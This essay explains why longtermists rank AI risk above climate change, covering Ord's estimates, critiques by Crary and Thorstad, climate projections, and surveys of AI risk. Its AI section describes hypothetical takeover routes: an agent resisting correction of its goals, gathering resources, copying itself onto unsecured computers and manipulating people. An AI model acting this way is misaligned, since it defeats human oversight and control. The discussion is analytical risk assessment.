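# How effective altruists and longtermists rank AI risk above climate change

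## What the ranking compares and why extinction counts for so much

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most with a given amount of money or time. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded it around 2010. Both later became leading advocates of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists and longtermists think an extra person or dollar does more good reducing risks from advanced AI than fighting climate change.

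Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives odds for the ways humanity could come to ruin over the next hundred years, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the moral case for longtermism to general readers. John Halstead, who researched climate for MacAskill's book, published a book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism* (2022). MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and keeps a ranked list of world problems. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics at the top. Climate change is in a lower group, with global health and factory farming.

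The ranking is about what to do with the next person or dollar, given what everyone else already does. Neither Halstead nor 80,000 Hours wants society to spend less on climate. Halstead helped set up a climate fund and would like governments to spend more.

80,000 Hours compares problems by multiplying three factors: scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little others work on it) and solvability (how well it responds to extra effort). AI scores higher than climate change on scale because 80,000 Hours gives extinction far more weight than any other harm.

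### Existential catastrophe and Ord's odds

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, Ord includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed few people. A high death toll alone is not enough, because the loss must be permanent. Covid-19 killed something over 20 million people and came nowhere near meeting the definition. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

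Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period and from a stated cause. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover the next 100 years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) | Multiple of the climate figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 33 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 | about 167 |

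Unaligned AI means a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. The total also includes smaller dangers and a 1 in 30 risk from unforeseen human-made threats.

These figures are Ord's own judgements. He offered them to show the right order of magnitude and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still rank first, by a factor of about eleven. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), a researcher who posts as MichaelA found even that margin of error surprisingly confident, and thought that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain however much research was done. If the figures could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the table could not settle which risk is larger.

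Four years later, in a February 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to give new numbers, saying that the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved very far. He did say that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, while the picture for AI was mixed, with many changes and no clear overall trend.

### The step from 99% to 100%

A hundredfold difference in existential risk matters for the ranking only if existential catastrophes are far worse than other disasters. 80,000 Hours argues that they are by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, the second war is about 1% worse, because it kills 8 billion people rather than 7.92 billion. If future people count too, it is vastly worse, because it also prevents every later generation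 from existing. If Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, that could be a million generations, at one per century.

The reasoning needs two premises. The first is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, which many people already accept when they worry about the climate their great-grandchildren will inherit. The second, which is more contested, is that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. Some philosophers hold instead that adding people is morally neutral and that what matters is how well people live. On that view, the war that kills everyone is still terrible because of the deaths it causes, but the absence of future generations does not make it worse.

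Longtermism also has a weaker and a stronger version. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book in The New Republic, pointed out that the book's main text calls the far future "a" key priority and leaves the stronger view, that it is "the" key priority, to an appendix. The weaker version is enough to support the ranking if the future gets a moderate share of the weight, because the numbers for the future are so large.

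### Alice Crary's objection

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), calls the focus on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging". On the theory, she objects that longtermists add up wellbeing across people and centuries from a detached standpoint. Crary thinks nobody can see from that standpoint what makes many harms wrong, because the wrong lies in the history and social relations that produced them. On this view, calculations about future populations have no sound basis, and the dispute over whether adding happy people makes the world better is empty.

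People are already dying and losing their homes because of climate change, and the losses fall hardest on racialised and Indigenous groups that past injustice has made vulnerable. Crary's moral objection is that a theory which classes these deaths among disasters humanity can survive leads its followers to treat them as less urgent.

Longtermists deny that their view requires this. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* rejects the idea that future generations matter to the total exclusion of the present one, and Halstead writes of a clear moral responsibility not to impose climate harms on poor countries. But 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) states that the rankings are based on total welfare and leave out considerations of justice. Crary is therefore right that the calculation omits one reason people might consider a harm more urgent,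 which is that its victims did least to cause it. This omission alone doesn't show that the next dollar should go to climate. Showing that would require weighing the injustice against a chance that everyone dies, and Crary rejects that kind of weighing altogether, so the disagreement is first about method and only then about AI or the climate.

Crary also objects on the longtermists' own terms. Ord grants that environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, and Crary asks why the indirect route should make it a lower priority. Halstead replies that the indirect risk is small too, and that anyone worried about war between great powers does better to work on their relations directly. His reply is an empirical claim that depends on the estimate of climate risk.

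### David Thorstad's arithmetic

Another criticism accepts most of the longtermists' ethics but disputes their calculations. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that total wellbeing is what matters and that future people count in full, but still finds that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

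Thorstad begins with a calculation by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term existential risk. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected hundred million lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those lives to exist, and each century brings its own risk. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the full billion years, *r* must stay below about two in a million. Ord puts the risk for the coming century at 1 in 6. The gain Bostrom calculates therefore depends on an enormous reduction in risk, which would have to be repeated by generations that nobody alive can control.

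In a simplified version of Thorstad's model, each century of human life has value *v*, and the risk of extinction is the same *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or five centuries' worth if the risk is 1 in 6. If people now cut the risk in this century alone by an amount *f*, the gain is *v* × *f*/*r*. At the same 1 in 6 risk, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.06 of a century, or about six years of human life at its present scale. Eliminating this century's risk entirely gains one century's worth. Oddly, as Thorstad stresses, any given reduction is worth less when the background risk is higher, because whoever survives this danger will probably fall to a later one, so longtermists who argue that the world is very dangerous may be undermining their own case.

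Thorstad applies the point to a published estimate for biosecurity, in which a $250 billion programme cuts biological risk by 1%. The most favourable of the estimate's three models puts the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the background risk is 20% a century and the benefit is confined to this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

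The last correction is to the number of future people. MacAskill pictures five million groups of ten billion people still to come. But fertility is falling nearly everywhere, and Thorstad cites projections in which it settles at about 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On those numbers, a war that kills everyone would be three to five times as bad as one that kills 99%, if the survivors of the second war recovered and had the same future. That difference is still large, but far smaller than in the original argument, which counted millions of future generations.

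Longtermists answer that risk will not stay constant. Ord describes a state of "existential security", in which humanity has brought the current risks under control and built the norms, treaties and institutions that keep risk low for good. The underlying forecast is that risk is high now but will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. If risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries instead of 0.06 of one.

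So the astronomical part of the case depends on a forecast about institutions that do not yet exist. Ord expects substantial progress over decades and cites growing attention at the United Nations. Thorstad replies that each generation would have to make sacrifices mostly for the benefit of later ones and could not make its successors do the same. He notes that MacAskill has also given reasons for doubt. No one can test the forecast today, and a reasonable person could give it anything from a small to a moderate probability. Even a small probability keeps the expected value high, because the benefit is more than a thousand times larger if the forecast is right.

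Thorstad's corrections have a less obvious effect on the comparison with climate change. They reduce the value of preventing existential catastrophes of every kind, so the existential risk from AI in Ord's table is still a hundred times that from climate change. But they also make deaths outside such catastrophes matter more by comparison, and climate change will certainly cause some of those.

### Counting only people alive now

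Halstead maintains that the ranking holds even if only current generations matter. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that reducing the chance of something that could kill everyone by 1% is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, without counting future people. That figure requires 1% to mean one percentage point, such as a drop from 10% to 9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 1% of its size, to 9.9%, is equivalent to saving about 8 million.

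The comparison itself is simple. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. For the climate side, Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, took a standard economic model of climate policy and added a function that links warming to death rates. With 4.1°C of warming by 2100, it yields 83 million extra deaths over the century. With 2.4°C, which would need full decarbonisation by 2050, the toll is 9 million, a saving of 74 million lives, as State of the Planet (2021), a Columbia University news site, reported. Dividing each toll by 8 billion gives the extinction risk at which AI would cause equally many expected deaths:

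| Climate projection | Deaths by 2100 | Equivalent AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 2.4°C | 9 million | about 1 in 900 |
| Bressler, 4.1°C | 83 million | about 1 in 100 |
| Bressler, most extreme case | nearly 300 million | about 1 in 27 |
| A disputed outside projection | 1 billion | 1 in 8 |

Only the projection in the last row would put climate change ahead of AI risk at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, and 80,000 Hours, which lists that projection, considers its methods ad hoc. Bressler's figures count only temperature-related deaths and omit those from floods, failed harvests and civil unrest, though Bressler accepts that the true number could be higher or lower. Treating Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of a climate catastrophe as a chance that everyone dies would add another 8 million expected deaths. This hardly changes the threshold at 4.1°C but raises the one at 2.4°C to about 1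 in 470.

A strict count of people alive now excludes many of those whom heat will kill in the 2080s and most of those who would die in an AI catastrophe in 2110. The 800 million figure therefore fits such a count only if the AI catastrophe comes within the next few decades.

Even if AI risk ranks above climate change, reducing it may not be the best use of money for people alive today. In a rough costing, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* supposes that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times more cheaply than the best global health charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would shrink the advantage to less than twofold. The paper concludes that, counting only present lives, reducing existential risk is a contender for the best use of money but not clearly the best.

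The most important qualification is that the 1 in 10 is an estimate of existential catastrophe, and people survive some existential catastrophes. Ord mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones, but, as MichaelA observed, never makes clear how much of this the figure includes. If extinction made up only half of the 1 in 10, expected deaths would be 400 million. Its share would have to fall to about a tenth for expected deaths from AI to match Bressler's figure for 4.1°C. Someone who cares only about people alive now needs to know the extinction share, but Ord's table doesn't list it separately.

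## How the risk from climate change is estimated

To estimate the existential risk from climate change, a researcher has to judge how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming that will cause, what damage the warming will do, and whether the damage could lead to extinction or a permanent collapse. Scientists have considerably narrowed the range of likely emissions and warming since Ord wrote *The Precipice*. Most of the remaining dispute is about damage, especially the damage warming could do by causing hunger, war and the failure of governments.

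### Emissions and warming

Halstead's report estimated that, under 2022 policies, warming would most likely reach about 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. In earlier estimates, 4°C was the likely outcome and the chance of 6°C was more than 10%.

Recent projections remain close to the central figure. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Halstead also expected policy to strengthen, citing a large American climate law that the Senate passed while he was writing,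 but the projections show no such improvement so far. Climate Action Tracker's current-policy figure has risen by 0.1°C since 2021, and the group now counts the United States among the countries rolling back climate action.

The most extreme emissions scenarios look less plausible than they did. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* explains that many of the grimmest forecasts used a scenario called RCP8.5, which would warm the world by nearly 5°C by 2100. In 2026, climate modellers adopted a new set of scenarios whose highest emissions path is lower than RCP8.5. But the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond.

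Part of this improvement comes from correcting an unrealistic starting point. In Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster estimate that the world was probably heading for about 3.5°C of warming before recent progress on policy and technology. That progress has therefore removed about 0.7°C of expected warming, rather than the 1.7°C that a comparison with RCP8.5 suggests. The distinction hardly matters for existential risk because, either way, extreme warming is less likely than people once feared.

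The warming from a given amount of carbon depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount, so eventual warming is about *S* × log₂(*C*/278), where *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is the pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a likely range for sensitivity of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C. Ord thought much of the existential risk came from that possibility.

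The IPCC has since narrowed the range for warming per doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C and put the chance of more than 5°C at 5%. With one or two doublings, warming would be 1.5–9°C under the old range and 2.5–8°C under the new one. Per doubling, the low end rose more than the high end fell, so the change is better news about extinction than about ordinary climate damage.

*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still uses the IPCC's range as its reference point. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) is an outlier. It infers 2°C to 7°C of warming per doubling of CO2 from measurements of stored heat, and contends that runaway warming is still possible. At the top of that range, two doublings would cause 14°C of warming. But the 2025 estimate relies on one kind of record, while the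 IPCC combined observations, models, the historical energy budget and evidence from ancient climates.

Burning every recoverable fossil fuel would be far worse than anything on the current path. Halstead's most likely estimate of the resulting warming is 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. Ord estimated 9°C to 13°C in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He assumed 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, whereas Halstead counts only 1,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes as recoverable because much of the world's coal is out of reach. Burning even that much would require big advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in clean technology.

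### Why extreme warming would leave survivors

The hottest case that 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* works through is 13°C of warming. It depends on a study of the clouds that shade large parts of the oceans. The study found that these clouds could break up at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 1,200 or 1,300 parts per million. This would add 8°C within years or decades, on top of at least 5°C of warming that would already have happened. Many scientists think the study's model is far too simple. Halstead takes the danger seriously but finds it hard to construct a plausible path to such concentrations.

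Heat becomes deadly when the wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity, stays above 35°C, because sweating can no longer cool the body. Some regions would begin to reach this level at about 7°C of warming. At 11–12°C, the places where most people now live would reach it. At 13°C, people in the tropics could not work outdoors for most of the year. But a large part of the Earth's land would remain habitable, and people could use air conditioning or move. Even in models with up to about 20°C of warming, Ord found substantial habitable areas, including coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet.

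If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities. Most land would stay above water, and the rise would take centuries. Tokyo has already adapted to a smaller relative rise in sea level, as the city sank by about four metres during the twentieth century.

Crop failure would kill more people. More than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and in places with a similar climate, though farmers could grow food in some regions that are now too cold. An expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted guessed that drought and failed harvests would kill hundreds of millions at 13°C of warming. The loss of insects would make little difference, since farm output would fall by only about 10% without any pollinators.

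In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill reaches a similar view of 7–10°C of warming. He expects it to be disastrous for poor countries in the tropics, but finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

Runaway warming is different because it would kill everyone. On Venus, water vapour from an evaporating ocean trapped heat, which evaporated more water, until the surface reached 462°C. In models of the Earth, runaway warming would require at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Burning 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon, slightly more than the highest estimate of what is recoverable, would raise the concentration to about 2,000. Thawing permafrost might add another degree in that scenario, and methane frozen under the seabed would probably escape over centuries or millennia.

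Halstead adds that the Earth has been as much as 17°C warmer several times without triggering a runaway greenhouse effect. Ord finds the distant past less reassuring because the continents were arranged differently, today's warming may be faster than any before it, and the temperature records are too coarse to show short spikes. He doesn't expect even the milder "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add 40°C, but he can't rule it out with great confidence.

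Halstead built several models of direct risk, the chance that climate change causes extinction by itself, and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. 80,000 Hours guesses that it is less than 1 in 1,000,000. Both figures are based on the known mechanisms above, and there is a strong case that those mechanisms would not cause extinction directly.

### The route through war

Indirect risk is the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe by making another danger worse. Halstead considers war between major powers the most important indirect risk. In this scenario, warming damages harvests in poor countries, the damage sets off civil conflicts, and some of those conflicts draw in other states.

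The evidence gets weaker at each step. Researchers agree that climate has so far contributed much less to civil conflict than poverty and weak government have, but they disagree strongly about the future. There is some evidence that countries in civil conflict get into more military disputes with other countries. Hardly anyone has studied whether climate change could start a war between major powers. Halstead finds it hard to see climate change driving a war between the United States and either Russia or China, and somewhat easier to see it driving one between India and either Pakistan or China. 80,000 Hours mentions water scarcity in Kashmir but is not sure that it would raise the risk of war.

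Halstead uses a rough model to put indirect risk at about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that removing any chance of war between great powers would lower total existential risk by about a tenth, or 1 in 60 in absolute terms. If so, climate change would account for 6% of the danger from such wars at Halstead's rough ceiling, and only 0.06% at his best guess. A 1% share would put the indirect risk at 1 in 6,000. Halstead need not accept Ord's figure for war, but the comparison shows how much his best guess depends on climate change playing almost no part in relations between the major powers.

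80,000 Hours now puts the risk from climate change at something like 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000 in an earlier version of its page. It reasons that the indirect risk, such as climate change contributing to a nuclear war, is at most a few orders of magnitude higher than the direct risk that heat or hunger kills everyone, which it puts at 1 in 1,000,000. This argument is weak because the size of the indirect risk has little to do with the size of the direct one.

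### What Ord's figure includes

Ord's 1 in 1,000 is higher than the other direct estimates mainly because he allows for mechanisms nobody has thought of. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or irrevocable collapse. But people are changing the climate in a way that may have no precedent, and scientists have missed such mechanisms before. They did not identify nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, until the early 1980s, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945.

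Ord also dates a catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, so if emissions this century made a collapse in 2300 unavoidable, he would count it as a catastrophe this century. In his estimate, he allows for the efforts he expects people to make rather than assuming they carry on as before.

Ord estimates indirect risk separately, at 0.1% to 1%. He means that climate change strains governments and international cooperation, leaving them less able to deal with other dangers.

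| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, direct | Existential catastrophe from climate change itself, including unknown mechanisms | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, indirect | Existential risk that climate change adds through other dangers | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Halstead, direct | Extinction | All time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
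| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe, mainly through war between major powers | None given with the figure | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Extinction | None given with the figure | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Contribution to other existential risks | None given with the figure | About 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's direct and indirect figures for climate change add up to between 0.2% and 1.1%, so his 10% figure for unaligned AI is between 9 and 50 times as large, compared with 100 times when only the direct climate risk is counted. However, the climate and AI figures overlap. Ord suggested that the strain from climate change might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth, and his figures for those risks already include that increase.

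80,000 Hours argues that unknowns should mostly cancel out, since some would make warming worse and others milder. The IPCC reasons this way about climate sensitivity. But the argument is much weaker for Ord's concern, which is what extreme warming might do to people, because an unknown benefit would not make up for an unknown way to die out. The hundredfold gap between Ord and Halstead on direct risk is therefore mostly a disagreement about how much probability to assign to unknown effects. New temperature projections can narrow the gap only by lowering the estimated probability of extreme warming.

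### Neglected extremes and cascading failures

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that climate change could become catastrophic and that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Luke Kemp, the lead author, wrote it at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where people rate the risk from climate change much higher than Ord does, as he acknowledged. The paper points out that IPCC reports devote too little space to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it is. In a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change, only 189 discussed extreme health effects or knock-on effects such as famine and conflict.

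*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) objects that the IPCC and public debate already overemphasise catastrophe, notably through RCP8.5. Scientists did use this implausibly high emissions path very often, but they seldom studied how societies would break down at high temperatures. Halstead agrees that indirect risks are under-researched but replies that high temperatures have become less likely, and evidence since 2022 supports him on emissions.

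One of the most alarming projections in *Climate Endgame* is that by about 2070, around 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, up from 30 million today. This assumes rapid population growth and 2.8°C of warming by 2070. The projection is weakened by Climate Action Tracker's estimate that, under current policies, warming would still be slightly below 2.8°C in 2100.

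Kemp and colleagues also cite an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C, because together the two figures imply a 13% chance that it falls between 4.5°C and 5°C.

The argument that climate change could set off cascades of crises is harder to answer. A cyclone can knock out power just before a deadly heatwave, so that air conditioning fails when people most need it. Crises can also spread between countries, as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did. *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (Beard et al., 2021) describes a "global systems death spiral", in which failing ecosystems and failing societies keep making each other worse. *Re-framing the threat of global warming* (Richards et al., 2021) uses 41 studies to map how climate change could lead through food shortages to conflict,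 migration and death.

The two sides' evidence can be compared most directly on food. Kemp and colleagues report that the yearly chance of the four main maize-producing regions losing more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C. Halstead relies on projections in which people on average still eat more at 4°C than they do today, because farming keeps improving. Both can be true, because average food consumption can rise even if bad years cause price shocks, export bans and unrest.

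For the wider economy, Halstead prefers models that add up the damage sector by sector, which estimate that 4°C of warming would cost about 5% of world output. He accepts that they leave out tipping points, conflict and possible effects on economic growth, but doubts that tipping points and slower growth would outweigh the expected rise in living standards. His judgement is about average incomes, so it doesn't settle how likely a chain of failures is. The maps of possible cascades don't settle this either, because they show how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. Better research on food shocks and conflict could narrow this part of the dispute.

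Kemp and colleagues and Halstead also disagree about whether to use probabilities at all, which more evidence would not settle. Kemp and colleagues argue that no one can objectively assign probabilities to climate damage, and suggest considering rules such as choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Halstead replies that people who refuse to quantify still judge which dangers matter most, and that numbers make those judgements easier to challenge, though he warns of false precision. The worst-outcome rule would not obviously rank climate change above AI, since the worst outcome of both is extinction.

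The two sides also measure different things. Kemp and colleagues find the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for scientific work. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. That would mean about 2 billion deaths, but it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, so they could be right about catastrophe even if Halstead's estimates of existential risk are correct.

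### Recovery after a collapse

Climate change could also make it harder to recover from a different disaster. Kemp and colleagues call this latent risk. Damage that a functioning society can manage may be too much for the survivors of a nuclear war. Halstead agrees that the survivors would have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate.

MacAskill worries about using up the coal that is easy to dig up. This coal powered the first industrial revolution, and a society that had lost modern technology might need it again to recover. Burning it now makes such a recovery less likely, whatever happens to the temperature. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument.

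Ord is wary of arguments from double catastrophes because the two probabilities have to be multiplied, and two independent 1 in 100 events coincide only once in 10,000 times. But once the accessible coal has been burned, it will be missing whenever a collapse comes, so the collapse is the only one of the two events that has to be unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that some other disaster destroys industrial civilisation, and that having burned the coal lowers the chance of recovery by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives an added existential risk of 1 in 1,000, which equals Ord's entire estimate of the direct existential risk from climate change. Both inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for the effect on recovery.

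## How the risk from AI is estimated

Ord multiplies two guesses to get his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from unaligned AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the next 100 years, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

The 50% estimate had some outside support. According to Ord, AI researchers and members of the public both put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century at about 50% in surveys. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

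Ord had much less evidence for his estimate of a 20% chance of losing control of AI. His main reason was that the people trying to make AI share human values found the work extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. He thought a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. With a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives, that range puts the total risk between 2.5% and 47.5%.

Ord also said that someone who put the total AI risk at 2% would not be far from his own view, because a small amount of evidence could move an estimate this uncertain by a factor of five. The difference matters more for the comparison with climate change. At 2%, AI risk would still be 20 times Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change, but only about 2 to 10 times his estimate of the direct and indirect risks combined.

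### Why a more capable AI might take control

People decide what happens to orangutans because people are more intelligent and better at communicating and working together. If AI systems surpassed people in these abilities, people would lose the advantage that put them in charge. Ord worries mainly about agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and much less about systems that only answer questions.

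The agents would also need goals that conflict with human interests. In *The Precipice*, Ord focuses mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Nobody knows how to write human values as a reward. An agent with a slightly wrong reward would have reason to gather money, computers and influence, which help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to stop people from correcting the reward, because a corrected agent would no longer pursue its present goal.

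Software could gain power without robots. Ord imagines a system that copies itself onto millions of unsecured computers and uses money, threats or temptation to get people to act for it. He points out that Hitler and Stalin gained power by manipulating other people. A system with copies everywhere and the resources of a state would be almost impossible to remove, so the loss of control could be permanent.

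Qureshi (2026) writes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, that once an AI can do an engineer's job, a company could run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. According to the article, such systems could more easily gather what they needed to overpower people if companies and governments had already given them crucial roles in the economy.

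Ord doubts that clear evidence of danger would stop developers from building such a system. If some developers put the chance of disaster at 50% and others at 2%, the ones who say 2% will go ahead, especially under commercial or military pressure.

Ord suggests that the AI might keep people around rather than kill everyone, because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. This outcome would still be an existential catastrophe, but it would weaken the argument that AI would rank first even if only people alive now counted.

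### MacAskill's estimate and the lock-in of values

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3%. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland considers this much too low. He infers from the same endnote that MacAskill saw about a 33% chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive by 2100. That makes the chance of a takeover, if such AI arrives, about 9%, less than half of Ord's 20%.

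Lifland's own estimate is 35%. It follows six steps from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2100, people can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks useful for gaining power | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 85% |
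| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive to use | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 80% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 35% |

These probabilities average about 84% per step. An average of 56% would give MacAskill's 3%, so fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can change the total more than tenfold. Carlsmith first estimated 5% by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. Among the report's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated 65% and Nate Soares at least 77%. Dividing the problem into steps showed where they disagreed but did not resolve the disagreement.

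MacAskill also describes how AI that does exactly what its owners want could cause a permanent loss. A government or small group could use it to impose one set of values permanently. Those values could persist after the rulers die, when successors would normally change course, because people can copy software exactly and keep it running indefinitely. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, describes a similar danger of "baking in errors we can't yet see". The 3% covers only misaligned takeover, so any risk from obedient AI is additional.

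MacAskill also distinguishes AI takeover from extinction, because AI systems could continue a civilisation of their own. He leaves open how good that civilisation would be, while Lifland thinks it would almost certainly be bad.

### Judgement instead of physical models

Estimates of climate risk also rely on judgement, but physical models and evidence from the Earth's past reduce how much is needed. Nobody has a comparable model of what an AI more intelligent than humanity would do, or any past case to test such a model against.

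Ord accepts that his AI figure is so high partly because AI has no precedent. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, which shows that these natural risks are low, but it has no similar record with AI. His 10% estimate is an average over a wide range of possible risks, and he expects that new evidence could change it a lot.

A sceptic might start with an estimate close to zero and ask for proof before raising it. Ord replies that assuming people will stay in control is also a strong claim about a technology nobody has built yet. This is a fair answer to someone who is certain AI will be safe, but it gives much less support for choosing 20% over 5%. With so little evidence, the final estimate depends largely on the starting point.

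### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The question set no time limit, while Ord's estimate covers 100 years.

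The median is half of Ord's figure, and the mean is well above it because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who wanted to weight every researcher equally when calculating expected harm would use the mean, but that would give the most worried researchers a lot of influence.

The survey's sample and questions also have problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers received invitations, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed that AI poses an existential risk.

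Forecasts of when AI would arrive depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of these surveys, along with the selection of optimistic researchers. Since wording moved the date by 69 years, the 5% is unlikely to be a precise measure of risk.

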